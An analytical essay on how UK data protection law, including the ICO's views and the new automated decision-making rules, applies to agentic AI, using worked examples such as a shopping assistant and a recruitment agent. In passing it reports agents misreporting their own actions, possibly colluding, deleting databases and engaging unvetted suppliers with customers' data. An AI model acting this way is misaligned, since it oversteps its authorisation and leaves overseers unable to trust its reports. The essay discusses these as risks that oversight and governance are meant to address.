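The US appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity reasoned that the user, not the agent's provider, was accessing Amazon's site. If similar reasoning in UK data protection law made all the processing Maya's, the exemption might leave nobody responsible for her friend's data. The ICO's test makes this less likely because it depends on the provider's actual influence.

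If Maya runs an openly available model on her own laptop, no provider handles the data, so there may be no one with a controller's duties towards her friend while the data stays there. Once the agent sends information to the retailer, the retailer is responsible for its own use of that information. This arrangement may remain unusual, since the ICO expects most people to get their assistants from companies.

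The exemption also has limits. If Maya were a landlord replacing a machine in a flat she lets, and her agent read her tenants' messages to choose a delivery day, the activity would not be purely personal. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. The facts differ from those of a shopping agent, but the case shows that a domestic motive is not always enough for the exemption to apply.

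### An agent that chooses a new supplier

Suppose the retailer's agent has promised Maya delivery on Thursday, but the usual courier is fully booked. The agent goes online, finds a courier that nobody at the retailer has heard of, accepts its terms and sends it Maya's name, address and telephone number.

The retailer is still responsible for the disclosure, because it deployed an agent that could appoint couriers. It is less certain whether the courier is a processor, or a controller in its own right because it decides how to use the data. *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds the same uncertainty when an agent sends data to translation or summarisation services that nobody has vetted.

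If the courier is a processor, the retailer must have a binding contract with it and sufficient guarantees that it will protect the data. An agent can accept a contract in seconds without anyone having checked the guarantees. If the courier is abroad, the rules on international transfers may apply too.

If the agent builder runs the agent as the retailer's processor, it needs the retailer's authorisation before it brings in another processor. Under the UK GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A builder whose agent freely brings in other companies could therefore take on duties it expected the retailer to have.

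The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that, under the Spanish guidance, organisations should review the contracts, terms and privacy policies of external services, and repeat the review as those services change. There is no time for this when an agent finds suppliers during a task. The simplest remedy is to give the agent a list of approved couriers and instruct it to ask a member of staff if none is available. The retailer may make some bookings late, but the agent won't send Maya's address to companies that nobody has checked.

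### Whether the idea of a controller still works

An open-ended agent decides many details that a controller would normally settle. Scholars disagree about whether the law is adequate for this.

According to the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, Ana Beduschi, a law professor at the university, argues that the GDPR remains an appropriate baseline, with support, and that agents are sophisticated tools, not controllers. But agents may choose methods, the order of tasks and new strategies, and so shape how the processing happens. This can create complex chains of accountability that make people's rights harder to enforce.

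Beduschi wants organisations to add documentation, audits, impact assessments and continuous monitoring. As agents become more autonomous, she would rely less on human intervention built into the process and more on oversight of the whole system, with the ability to adjust or stop it. Developers would build the safeguards, and deployers would check that these are switched on, audit the agent's outputs and report incidents.

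One defence of the controller concept is that a controller need only make the overarching decisions and can leave operational details to the agent. If the retailer permits its agent to search two databases, the choice of which to search first is a detail. The defence is weaker if the agent can search the whole web, because nobody at the retailer has then chosen the sources or categories of data, which the ICO counts among the overarching decisions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that a controller which deploys a system able to make such decisions cannot disclaim responsibility for what the system does.

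The National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) disagrees that the existing framework is adequate. It argues that the GDPR assumes a human controller who decides in advance what data to collect, how to use it and when to delete it. An agent given a broad goal, such as mapping "regional market sentiment", chooses its sources as it goes, so its controller cannot know in advance whether it will collect personal data. The article warns that advance statements about data collection could become a legal fiction. It proposes compliance checks while agents run, more local processing, and a new legal position for individuals, who would no longer be passive "data subjects" under a controller.

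This objection is stronger against the rules on purpose than against the idea of a controller. Unpredictable behaviour makes it harder for the retailer to comply, but it does not show that someone else should be responsible. Employers can be liable for unforeseen acts by their staff. The article's proposed checks would also need an organisation to run them.

The two sides are closer on practical measures than their conclusions suggest. Navaie (2025), in *From rights to runtime*, argues that agents need enforceable, observable controls rather than a new theory of privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that the main task is to make existing, fragmented duties work across supply chains.

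*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that treating the agent as the controller's instrument settles who is liable for the processing, but not whether the agent's action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. If the retailer's agent sends a courier Maya's entire purchase history, holding the retailer responsible does not prevent the disclosure.

### The controls that deployers keep

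Prevention depends on the controls around the agent. The ICO notes that many agents under development let whoever deploys them decide which actions the agent can take. For example, an agent might buy things up to a set price, ask permission to spend more and block illegal purchases. Deployers can also restrict the agent to certain internal information, or make it ask before opening particular personal data. Many agents also let people review their actions live, by showing the browser as they use it or describing what they are doing.

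These controls address different risks. Maya's £500 limit guards against an expensive purchase, but her agent could stay within it and still send a lender her whole bank statement. Access permissions that let the agent see her balance but not her transactions, for example, would protect her data better. Live review helps only if someone is watching, and a view of the browser is better evidence than the agent's description, which may be wrong.

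The ICO accepts that these controls may not always be enough. As agents learn more and work in less predictable settings, users find it harder to specify exactly what they want. An agent may misinterpret an instruction, and several agents may even collude. With less human oversight, mistakes may also go unnoticed for longer. Some experts the ICO cites therefore oppose developing fully autonomous AI, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond set limits.

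The ICO also thinks suppliers cannot leave all of this to the public. Most people are unlikely to have the skills to set up or update a governance scheme, or to fix a problem in an agent that works too fast for them to follow. The ICO wants suppliers to have good governance before they sell an agent, and to make sure it suits the customer and the task. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* suggests layers of protection, in which suppliers would build in basic safeguards, organisations would add limits on sources and permissions, and users would choose what information to share.

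A supplier that is a controller or processor has legal duties, but a company that only sells software and never handles the personal data may be neither. The ICO points to a recital that encourages such developers to build products that help their customers comply, which is weaker than a direct duty. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* therefore slightly overstates the law when it concludes that the burden may fall on suppliers. A retailer that buys this kind of software should check the safeguards itself and write its requirements into the contract.

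### Accountability inside an organisation

An organisation cannot control agents that it does not know about. The ICO warns that a DPO may struggle to oversee new uses of personal data when staff experiment with agents. For example, an employee at the retailer might connect an agent to the complaints inbox to save time, without asking anyone. The agent could then read Maya's messages, perhaps including one about an illness that makes a broken washing machine more urgent.

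The retailer normally remains responsible even if the employee chose to use the agent on their own initiative, because the agent is handling customers' data for the retailer's work. The household exemption does not apply either. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, mentions stories of agents that forwarded email chains inappropriately or deleted whole databases. An employee may notice the time saved but not these risks.

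The ICO expects staff to use agents without approval in two of its four scenarios, one with weak agents and one with highly capable agents. Better technology may therefore not solve the problem, since staff have more reason to use a more useful agent. The ICO suggests clear limits on what employees can do with agents, and closer cooperation between the DPO and the head of information security. A ban alone might lead staff to hide their use more, so the retailer would also do well to offer them an approved agent.

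Another difficulty is that staff or software may create an agent for a single task and delete it minutes later. If the retailer keeps no separate record, it may be unable to tell Maya which files the agent opened or where it sent her address.

The ICO says that agents may need to keep readable, verifiable and accurate records of their decisions, particularly because their goals or decisions can drift over time. A useful log of Maya's delivery would show that the agent read her address at 14:02 and sent it to a named courier at 14:03, and which permission it relied on. A thousand lines of code might contain the same facts but would be of little use to a DPO answering a complaint. *From Rights to Runtime* also lists readable activity logs and traceability among the measures developers can apply now.

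Logs can also create risks, because a complete record of Maya's purchase would copy much of her personal data into another file, which the retailer must also protect and eventually delete. The ICO wants more research on how much personal data organisations need to store to govern agents. In many cases, a log could record that the agent opened a bank statement without copying the statement.

Someone must also read the logs, and the ICO suggests that organisations may need a separate system, possibly another agent, to monitor and interpret them and intervene when necessary. This system should be separate because an agent that misunderstands its task may also misreport what it did. But a monitoring agent can make mistakes too, and the ICO is unsure whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively. Splitting a job among several specialised agents may improve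 accuracy but make it harder to trace which agent used which data.

The organisation, not its data protection officer (DPO), remains accountable for compliance. If a retailer's DPO warns against letting an agent appoint unknown couriers and the directors approve it anyway, the retailer is accountable for that decision.

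## When an agent's decision counts as automated

If an organisation's agents decide who gets a refund, a loan or a job, the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) may add to its duties.

The report's executive summary lists an increase in automated decision-making (ADM) as a risk, but in the risks chapter the ICO says only that developers and organisations "may include" it in agentic systems. An organisation that uses agents to make decisions about people would need to consider how the decisions affect them, how to tell them about the automation, how to let them contest the result, and how a human can intervene effectively. Intervention may be the hardest, because an agent makes many decisions and takes many actions on the way to its goal, which could leave people fewer chances to correct it.

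The ICO gives the subject only a few paragraphs, and the law changed four weeks after it published them.

### From a prohibition to a right of challenge

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that had legal effects for them or affected them in a similarly significant way. The right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, domestic law authorised it, or the person had given explicit consent. The law firm Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces the old text. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, explains that people also had the right to obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision.

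Section 80 of the DUAA replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought the section fully into force on 5 February 2026. The old safeguards still apply to decisions taken before that date.

| | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Solely automated decisions with significant effects are prohibited, with three exceptions | Such decisions are allowed, with safeguards and two restrictions |
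| "Solely automated" | No definition in the article | No meaningful human involvement in taking the decision |
| Ordinary personal data | Contract, legal authority or explicit consent | Any lawful basis except recognised legitimate interests |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give views, a right to contest | The same three, plus information about the decisions taken |

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the new regime as "a right of challenge with safeguards". For example, a lender that wants an agent to refuse small loans without human review no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions. The lender can rely on legitimate interests if it passes the usual three-part test and puts the safeguards in place, but it cannot rely on *recognised* legitimate interests, which doesn't require weighing an organisation's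 purpose against the person's interests.

Article 22B sets a tighter rule for special category data. An organisation cannot make a solely automated significant decision based even partly on such data unless it meets one of two conditions. Either the person has explicitly consented to all the processing on which the decision is based, or the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest. If the lettings company's agent rejects an applicant partly because of her letter about a disability benefit, the whole decision falls under Article 22B, even if the agent gave more weight to her income. An agent may also infer sensitive facts that nobody gave it, which makes the restriction harder to comply with.

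Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, describe decisions that do or do not have a similarly significant effect, and add to the safeguards. Ministers could tighten the rules for agents by specifying, for instance, that approving a list of rejections with one click is not meaningful involvement, or loosen them by specifying that some kinds of quick review are.

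### Three tests for an automated decision

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. One part of it, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains that the ADM rules apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved.

The ICO defines a *decision* broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. Software that only applies a rule set by a human does not make a decision. For example, a shop's software makes no decision when it rejects a type of payment card the shop doesn't accept. A lettings platform's software does make a decision if it weighs someone's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks a lease. Agents will often make decisions in this sense, because people give them instructions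 that need interpretation, such as to reject "weak" applications.

A *significant decision* has a legal effect, such as refusing a benefit or imposing a fine, or a similarly significant effect on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. Automatic refusal of online credit counts, so the rules could apply if the lender's software refused Maya the £100 loan her agent proposed. A film recommendation usually does not count. The ICO says dynamic pricing can also affect people's choices, so the retailer's agent might make a significant decision when it sets a customer's price, although £30 off a washing machine is unlikely to be enough. Under Article 22A the effect does not have to be harmful, whereas the DUAA's parallel rules for the police cover only adverse effects.

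Under the draft, *meaningful human involvement* should mean that someone with the authority, discretion and training to change the outcome considers the relevant data for each person affected before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave decisions about some people unchecked. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either, so writing an agent's instructions presumably does not. Organisations must also consider how far a decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour, because reviewers may find a profile hard to explain or challenge.

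The UK GDPR test is stricter than the DUAA's test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under the UK GDPR, the decision still counts as automated if nobody uses that opportunity.

Much of this test is older than the DUAA. The ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, required human involvement to be active and "not just a token gesture". The DUAA wrote this idea into the UK GDPR but removed the general prohibition that had given organisations a strong reason to involve a human.

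The definitions could still change. The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO consults on automated decision-making, including profiling*, its questions included whether organisations agreed with the definitions of a decision, a significant decision and a solely automated decision. On 13 November the ICO still described its guidance on AI and ADM as "forthcoming". The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice.

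### One job, 500 applicants

Suppose an employer asks an AI recruitment agent to help fill a job. The agent writes the advert, filters 500 applications, interviews 40 applicants by chat and passes five to a manager, who meets them and hires one.

The manager's choice is not the only decision, because the agent has already turned away most of the applicants before the manager sees anyone. In *What is ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, the ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a human was involved at the right point.

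Suppose also that 120 applicants answer "no" when the application form asks whether they have the right to work in the UK.

| Step | People rejected | Significant decision? | Solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the advert | 0 | No, it does not concern a particular person | Does not arise |
| The agent rejects those without the right to work | 120 | No, if a human set the question and the required answer | Does not arise |
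| The agent assesses the other 380 applications and keeps 40 | 340 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent interviews 40 people by chat and keeps five | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| The manager interviews five people and hires one | 4 | Yes | No |

The agent therefore makes 375 rejections that fall under the ADM rules. Its choices of whom to keep are also significant decisions, though few of the people it keeps will contest them.

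*Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives the example of an employer that uses tools such as an AI chatbot interview to give each candidate a "fit" score and automatically rejects those below a pass mark. The ICO classes this as automated decision-making even though the hiring manager chose the desired skills in advance. It treats fixed questions about essential requirements differently because the tool only applies a rule that a human has set.

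An agent that writes the job advert could blur this distinction. If it adds a degree to the essential requirements and then rejects everyone without one, no human has set the rule, and the employer would find it hard to argue that the agent was only following instructions. A manager should therefore approve the requirements before the advert appears.

The manager who sees only the final five is not meaningfully involved in the 375 rejections, because the manager never considered the rejected applicants' information. This is true even if the manager set the criteria, which is part of designing the process, and was free to open any rejected application. In the ICO's example, managers interview the highest scorers and reject the rest by hand without considering every application. The ICO still finds no meaningful human involvement in those rejections.

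The employer could try to add a human in several ways:

- The manager receives a list of 375 names and scores and clicks "confirm". This is rubber-stamping, so the decisions remain solely automated.
- The manager reads 20 of the rejected applications. This might reveal a fault in the agent, but it is a spot check and leaves 355 people without a review.
- A trained recruiter reads all 380 applications and all 40 interviews alongside the agent's scores, and decides each case before anyone hears the result. This is meaningful involvement. At three minutes an application, the first stage alone would take 19 hours.

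The employer may instead accept that it is carrying out ADM and provide the safeguards. Suppose the agent rejects Daniel because it treats a two-year gap in his CV as a sign of unreliability. Under the ICO's draft chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the employer would have to explain the decision in his case, and a general statement that it uses AI would not be enough. The explanation should include the factors that counted against him and how he can challenge the result. Daniel could then reply that he had spent those two years caring for his father.

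Daniel could also ask for *human intervention*, in which a person reviews the decision after the employer has applied it. This is a safeguard within the ADM rules, whereas *human involvement* before a decision is applied can take it outside those rules. The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the rejection and should consider both the original data and Daniel's new information. The employer must act on the request without undue delay and within a month, though it can take two more months if the request is complex.

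If Daniel had written on his CV that the gap was for cancer treatment and the agent counted it against him, Article 22B would apply as well. The employer probably couldn't rely on explicit consent, because the ICO considers consent unlikely to be an appropriate basis for most recruitment. The employer would do better to stop the agent from using the information or have a human make the decision. Whoever decides, marking someone down for cancer treatment could also be unlawful discrimination.

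### A refund refused

Customer service decisions are harder to classify. Suppose Maya's washing machine stops working after a week and she asks the retailer for her £449 back. The retailer's AI agent refuses, and no employee sees the case.

The agent made a decision of its own if it concluded from her photographs and messages that she had overloaded the machine, but not if it only applied the retailer's rule by comparing the date of her request with a fixed deadline.

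It is less clear whether that decision is significant. The refusal does not remove any right to a refund that Maya has under consumer law, so it may have no legal effect. But in its draft, the ICO tells organisations to consider the effect on a person's financial circumstances, and Maya had only £71 left until payday. The same refusal might hardly matter to a wealthier customer, and a refused refund on a £15 kettle would rarely matter to anyone. The case for calling the decision significant would be stronger if the agent refused because it had profiled Maya as a likely fraudster, especially if the retailer then closed her account. The ICO says that freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant decision.

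A retailer often cannot tell which customers badly need the money, and it should not collect their bank statements to find out. Under the draft, an organisation should apply the safeguards to all the decisions unless it is confident that it can separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not. For a retailer, this might mean giving every refused customer a specific reason and a way to reach an employee who can pay the refund. Many shops already have a complaints team that could do this. If an employee reviewed the evidence before the agent sent the refusal, and could change the outcome, the ADM rules would not apply.

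### What human reviewers do in practice

Whether a decision counts as automated depends on whether people actually review what the system recommends. The ICO's best evidence comes from recruitment. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, which it published alongside the draft guidance.

The ICO's evidence indicated that most of these employers were using their tools to make solely automated decisions, though they believed the tools only supported human ones. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, explains how this happened. Employers usually required managers to review candidates' scores on a dashboard and select people by hand. When there were many applications, managers concentrated on the highest scores and were unlikely to look at lower-ranked candidates' scores or answers.

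In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads only the green applications and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. So for the same job, successful candidates get a human decision and unsuccessful candidates get an automated one. A manager using an agent that ranks 380 applications would be tempted to do the same, and might be even less inclined to check the lower-ranked candidates if the agent's top choices had been good in the past.

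The ICO reports in another chapter, *Key findings*, that many employers had not put the required safeguards in place because they did not realise they were carrying out ADM. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting recruitment decisions, which they could build on.

Employers took part in the study voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or give the number of employers behind each finding. Those willing to talk to a regulator may have been more careful than average, so employers in general could be doing worse. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Zinc sells background checks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the figure measures self-reported automation, not the quality of human review.

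The ICO also did not measure how often a reviewer who reads an application carefully corrects a bad recommendation. Its findings are good evidence that managers often fail to review low-scoring candidates, but it studied employers' processes rather than their outcomes. Employers could help fill this gap by monitoring the results of human reviews that people request, as the draft guidance advises. Frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system, but few reversals could mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers defer to it.

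### The case for and against the new rules

According to Solicitors Journal's *Exploring the Data (Use and Access) Act*, the government argued that the Act would simplify the rules and encourage innovation while maintaining high standards of data protection. John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, supported the Act overall. The law firm Freshfields identified new opportunities for businesses to use automated decision-making and AI in *UK data reforms unpacked* (2025).

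In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO points out that automation can help employers handle many applications quickly and consistently. Criteria written into a system are also easier to audit than the habits of 20 managers. The ICO's research on public attitudes found that people were generally comfortable with automated CV filtering but wary of tools that rely more on profiling, such as online behavioural assessments.

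The new rules may also make employers more open about automation. Under the old Article 22, an employer that admitted to rejecting applicants automatically needed an exception, which gave it a reason to call a manager's glance a review. It can now acknowledge the automation and offer the safeguards.

Some lawyers doubt that businesses needed the change. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* says businesses had lobbied for ADM without always realising that it was already legal and only needed human oversight in some circumstances. That criticism is fair for a lender with a contract to perform, but less fair for recruiters. Consent and contract were two of the three old exceptions, and the ICO considers both unlikely to be a suitable lawful basis in most recruitment. The old law therefore probably prohibited many of the 375 rejections in the example, and the new law allows them.

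The objection to the change is that it moves the main protection from before a decision to after it. The EU has kept the old rule, and a recent Dutch case shows the difference. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for deactivating some permanently. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, argued that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

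The UK GDPR no longer generally requires that prior review when a decision uses only ordinary personal data. A company in Uber's position could still break UK law by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions, which the authority also found Uber had done. But a UK company that gave drivers clear information and a real chance to challenge the result could lawfully suspend them first and involve a human later.

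This shift matters more as agents spread, because an agent can reject hundreds of people in minutes, while each of them has to complain separately. Some will lack the time or confidence to complain, and others may depend on the regulator if the employer ignores them. The regulator has itself been accused of ignoring thousands of complaints, and in June 2026 it was threatened with legal action over this, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

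Timing is another weakness. An employer that answers Daniel's challenge after four weeks may meet the ICO's deadline but have already filled the job. The draft guidance does tell organisations to consider how far people can reverse a decision's effects within a certain time. For recruitment, that should mean reviewing challenges before making an offer, or keeping a place open until reviews are complete.

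## Open-ended tasks, necessary data and sensitive inferences

The ADM rules apply only to significant decisions, but purpose limitation and data minimisation apply whenever an agent handles personal data, even to order milk. Both principles are hard to apply to general-purpose agents. An organisation must state its purpose before it collects personal data, and that purpose limits how much data it can use. But people value general-purpose agents because they can handle requests that nobody anticipated at sign-up.

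### A purpose for each stage

Section 71 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b) of the UK GDPR, to make clear that it also covers data collected from sources other than the person concerned. Agents get much of their data from such sources, including websites, databases and other people's messages.

The ICO applies the usual rule that an organisation must have a clear purpose for the information its agent uses, including information the agent collects while running, and must explain that purpose clearly. Developing and using an agent involves several stages with different data, so each stage should have its own purpose. The ICO warns against purposes so broad that they cover everything an agent might do.

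The reasoning about stages comes from the ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence*, part of its 2024 consultation. The ICO treats training a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, even if one company does both. Each purpose must be specific enough for the developer, the people whose data is used and the ICO to understand. The ICO gives "processing data for the purpose of developing a generative AI model" as an example of a purpose that is too broad. It accepts that purposes are harder to define at early stages, but still expects developers to consider what the model might do and where others might deploy it.

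Running Maya's errands and improving the model are therefore separate purposes for her assistant's provider. If the provider collected her grocery order to get food delivered, it must check whether training on the order is compatible with that purpose. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, updated in March 2026, tells organisations to consider the link between the two purposes, what the person would expect, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and any safeguards. The rules are stricter if the organisation originally relied on consent. Even a compatible new use needs a lawful basis.

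The ICO's example of incompatible reuse is a GP who gives a patient list to their spouse's travel agency so that the agency can offer holidays to patients who need to recuperate. An agent with access to both a clinic's records and its marketing software could reuse patient data in a similar way without anyone planning it.

### Three purpose statements for one assistant

The table applies the reasoning in the ICO's chapter on risks to three purpose statements that the provider of Maya's assistant might write about groceries. The chapter does not include sample wording for an agent's purpose.

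| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| "We use your information to help with everyday tasks and improve our services." | Too broad. It could justify reading Maya's email, bank statements and diary, and training a model on them. |
| "When you ask for groceries, we use your list, address, spending limit and last three months of grocery orders to choose products, place the order and arrange delivery." | Workable. It names the task and the data but lets the agent choose the shop and find substitutes. |
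| "We use your list to order the named items from one supermarket on Fridays." | Too narrow. The agent goes beyond it if the oat milk is out of stock or the only delivery slot is on Saturday. |

The narrow statement is lawful, but the provider would have to keep rewriting it and telling customers about the changes. The workable statement covers only groceries, so the provider would need similar statements for bills and the diary.

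Some requests will still be ones that nobody foresaw. If Maya asks for help planning her father's funeral, the assistant could tell her which new information it would use and why before it opens anything. The provider would then be specifying the purpose when she makes the request. The ICO does not propose this method, but it fits the rule that organisations must tell people about a new purpose before reusing their data.

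Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) go further in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*. They propose limiting an agent's data to what the user's task needs, because companies tend to define their own purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". This would stop a provider from widening the limit through its privacy notice. The limit works less well when the user's request is vague, such as "sort out my house move", and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to determine what data a request in ordinary language requires.

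### How much context an agent needs

Once an organisation has a purpose for using personal data, it can apply the data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c). The data must be adequate as well as limited, so using too little can also be a breach. For example, an agent given only half of Maya's address may send her shopping to a neighbour.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how to apply this to agents. Many wanted users or organisations to choose in advance what an agent can access for a specific purpose. Some of them suggested allowing more access once the agent had proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents a wide range of information from the start, with some controls, because context helps them learn, perform better and personalise their service.

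The ICO's position is closer to the first group's. It says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it "might be useful in the future", and that they need a justifiable reason for the agent to use it. The ICO notes the objection that restrictions would greatly limit what agents can do, but answers that lawful development will depend on tools for managing access.

An experiment in *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives this position some support. The researchers gave shopping agents requests that included personal details the purchase did not need, such as a recent divorce in a request for glucose test strips. When they removed these details, the agents' success rate rose in seven of twelve settings, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell in one. The largest gains may be overstated because they came from a system in which the agent reported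 its own success. The researchers had also labelled the details as irrelevant beforehand, whereas the stakeholders who want more context are thinking of details whose relevance nobody can predict.

Personalisation is the harder case because a provider could declare "a personalised service" as its purpose and then argue that it needs Maya's whole history to deliver it. The ICO expects growing demand for personalisation to make data minimisation harder, but it does not say how much personalisation a provider can build into its purpose. A sensible test would be whether each kind of data noticeably improves the task Maya asked for. Three months of grocery orders might pass, but her messages to friends would not.

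### Least privilege, permission prompts and masking

The ICO compares managed access to the principle of *least privilege*, under which each user or program can reach only what its task needs. It also suggests asking a human for permission and masking personal information. The ICO offers these as possible ways to meet the legal duty of minimisation, but says it is unclear which technical measures will eventually work best. The law firm Lewis Silkin turned least privilege into a recommended action for organisations.

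For Maya's groceries, least privilege might mean a tool that returns her address and the times she is free for a delivery but cannot open her diary. The limit holds even if the model gets its task wrong. But someone must work out in advance what each task needs, and if they miss something, the agent will fail or need the user's input. For example, an agent without access to Maya's email cannot find a shopping list she keeps there.

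A permission prompt handles such exceptions by letting the agent ask to open that one email. But prompts interrupt people, and someone who sees 20 a day may start approving them unread. Prompts also don't work when nobody is there to answer. Some suppliers now involve users less in approvals. According to Kochar and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) gives approval instead of the user.

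Masking hides information from the model. The courier needs Maya's real address, but the model that chooses the groceries could work with a placeholder, which other software replaces when it places the order. Deciding what to hide is difficult because tasks often need sensitive information, so a filter has to take account of necessity as well as sensitivity. *Minim* (2026) tested a system that filters web pages on the user's side before an agent reads them. The system kept about 95% of the elements that were critical to the task and cut a measure of sensitive exposure to about a tenth of what it was with the full page. A cruder filter that kept only the least sensitive elements preserved just 4% of the critical ones.

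User controls can protect people only if products include them. In October 2026 Kochar and colleagues examined the documented privacy settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Fourteen of 29 applicable products let people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data for advertising, but only seven of 29 let them opt out of analytics or product improvement, and six of 30 let them opt out of review by company staff. The researchers did not test the settings, and they viewed the documents from the United States, so UK users may have different options.

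### Pregnancy in a shopping basket

Even an agent that reads only grocery orders can infer sensitive information from them. Suppose Maya lets a supermarket's agent plan her weekly shop using her past purchases. She stops buying wine and starts buying prenatal vitamins. The agent infers that she is pregnant, replaces her usual Brie with a hard cheese and adds offers for nappies. Her partner sees the offers before she has told anyone about the pregnancy.

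The purchase record is personal data, but it is probably not special category data by itself, since Maya could have bought the vitamins for her sister. According to the ICO's *What is special category data?*, an organisation processes special category data if it intends to make an inference linked to one of the special categories, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference. Pregnancy can fall within these categories because it may reveal information about health. It does not matter how confident the organisation is or whether the inference is correct, though a false inference raises further problems under the accuracy principle.

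The supermarket would therefore process special category data if it had designed the agent to recognise pregnancy and adjust the basket. The position is less clear if it had only told the agent to "make the shop more helpful" and the agent had started doing this on its own. The ICO's test depends on what the organisation intends, and the ICO maintains that agents have no intent, so the supermarket could argue that nobody intended the inference.

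The ICO's comments on agents weaken this argument. The ICO says organisations should assess whether an agent could infer and use special category data while pursuing its purpose, even when that purpose does not involve such data. A supermarket that makes this assessment will probably find that shopping habits can reveal pregnancy, illness or religion. If it then lets the agent act on those inferences, it will struggle to argue that the result was unintended. A supermarket that never makes the assessment should not be better off, but neither the guidance nor the report settles whether it would be.

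The UK has already had a case about health inferences from shopping. The catalogue company Easylife treated 80 of the 122 products in its health catalogue as triggers for marketing, according to The Independent's *Catalogue Easylife fined £1.48m for using personal details to sell health items*. If someone bought a jar opener, the company assumed they had arthritis and phoned to sell them joint patches. The ICO found Easylife was processing special category data without a lawful basis. It later agreed to reduce the fine for this to £250,000, but Easylife accepted the findings (ICO, 2023).

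The Easylife case shows that inferring illness from ordinary purchases can break the law. But the company deliberately chose which purchases to treat as signs of illness, so the case does not settle how the law applies when an agent finds a pattern nobody told it to look for.

### The lawful basis and the extra condition

Contract is the natural lawful basis under Article 6 for using Maya's list, address and payment details, because the supermarket cannot deliver her order without them. It is unlikely to cover the inference that she is pregnant, since the supermarket can deliver groceries without knowing this. Consent is the most realistic basis for the inference. Legitimate interests would be difficult to rely on because, although selling nappies is a legitimate commercial aim, most customers would not expect a supermarket to work out that they are pregnant, and the discovery could harm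 them.

The inference also needs a condition under Article 9. Most conditions cover matters such as medical care, legal claims or a substantial public interest, which do not fit grocery offers, so explicit consent is the one that remains. According to the ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?*, an organisation that cannot meet another condition or obtain valid explicit consent cannot use the data, however good its reason. The aim of keeping Maya away from unsafe cheese would not remove this requirement.

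Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must give it through a clear action and be able to withdraw it at any time. For *explicit* consent, the person must also expressly confirm it. The ICO's March 2026 draft, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, says this is likely to involve naming the type of sensitive data and asking for explicit consent separately from any other consent.

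An agent that makes unexpected inferences can hardly meet these requirements:

- The supermarket cannot name the type of data in advance if it does not know what the agent will infer. "Anything we learn from your shopping" is not specific.
- If the agent waits until it has found a pattern and then asks, "May I use the fact that you seem to be pregnant?", it has already made the inference. The question could also reveal it to anyone looking at Maya's screen.
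- If the vitamins were for her sister, the inference could be about her sister, and Maya cannot consent for her.
- If Maya withdraws her consent, the supermarket has to find the inference in the agent's memory and in any other system that received it. The ICO warns that complex data flows make such removal harder.

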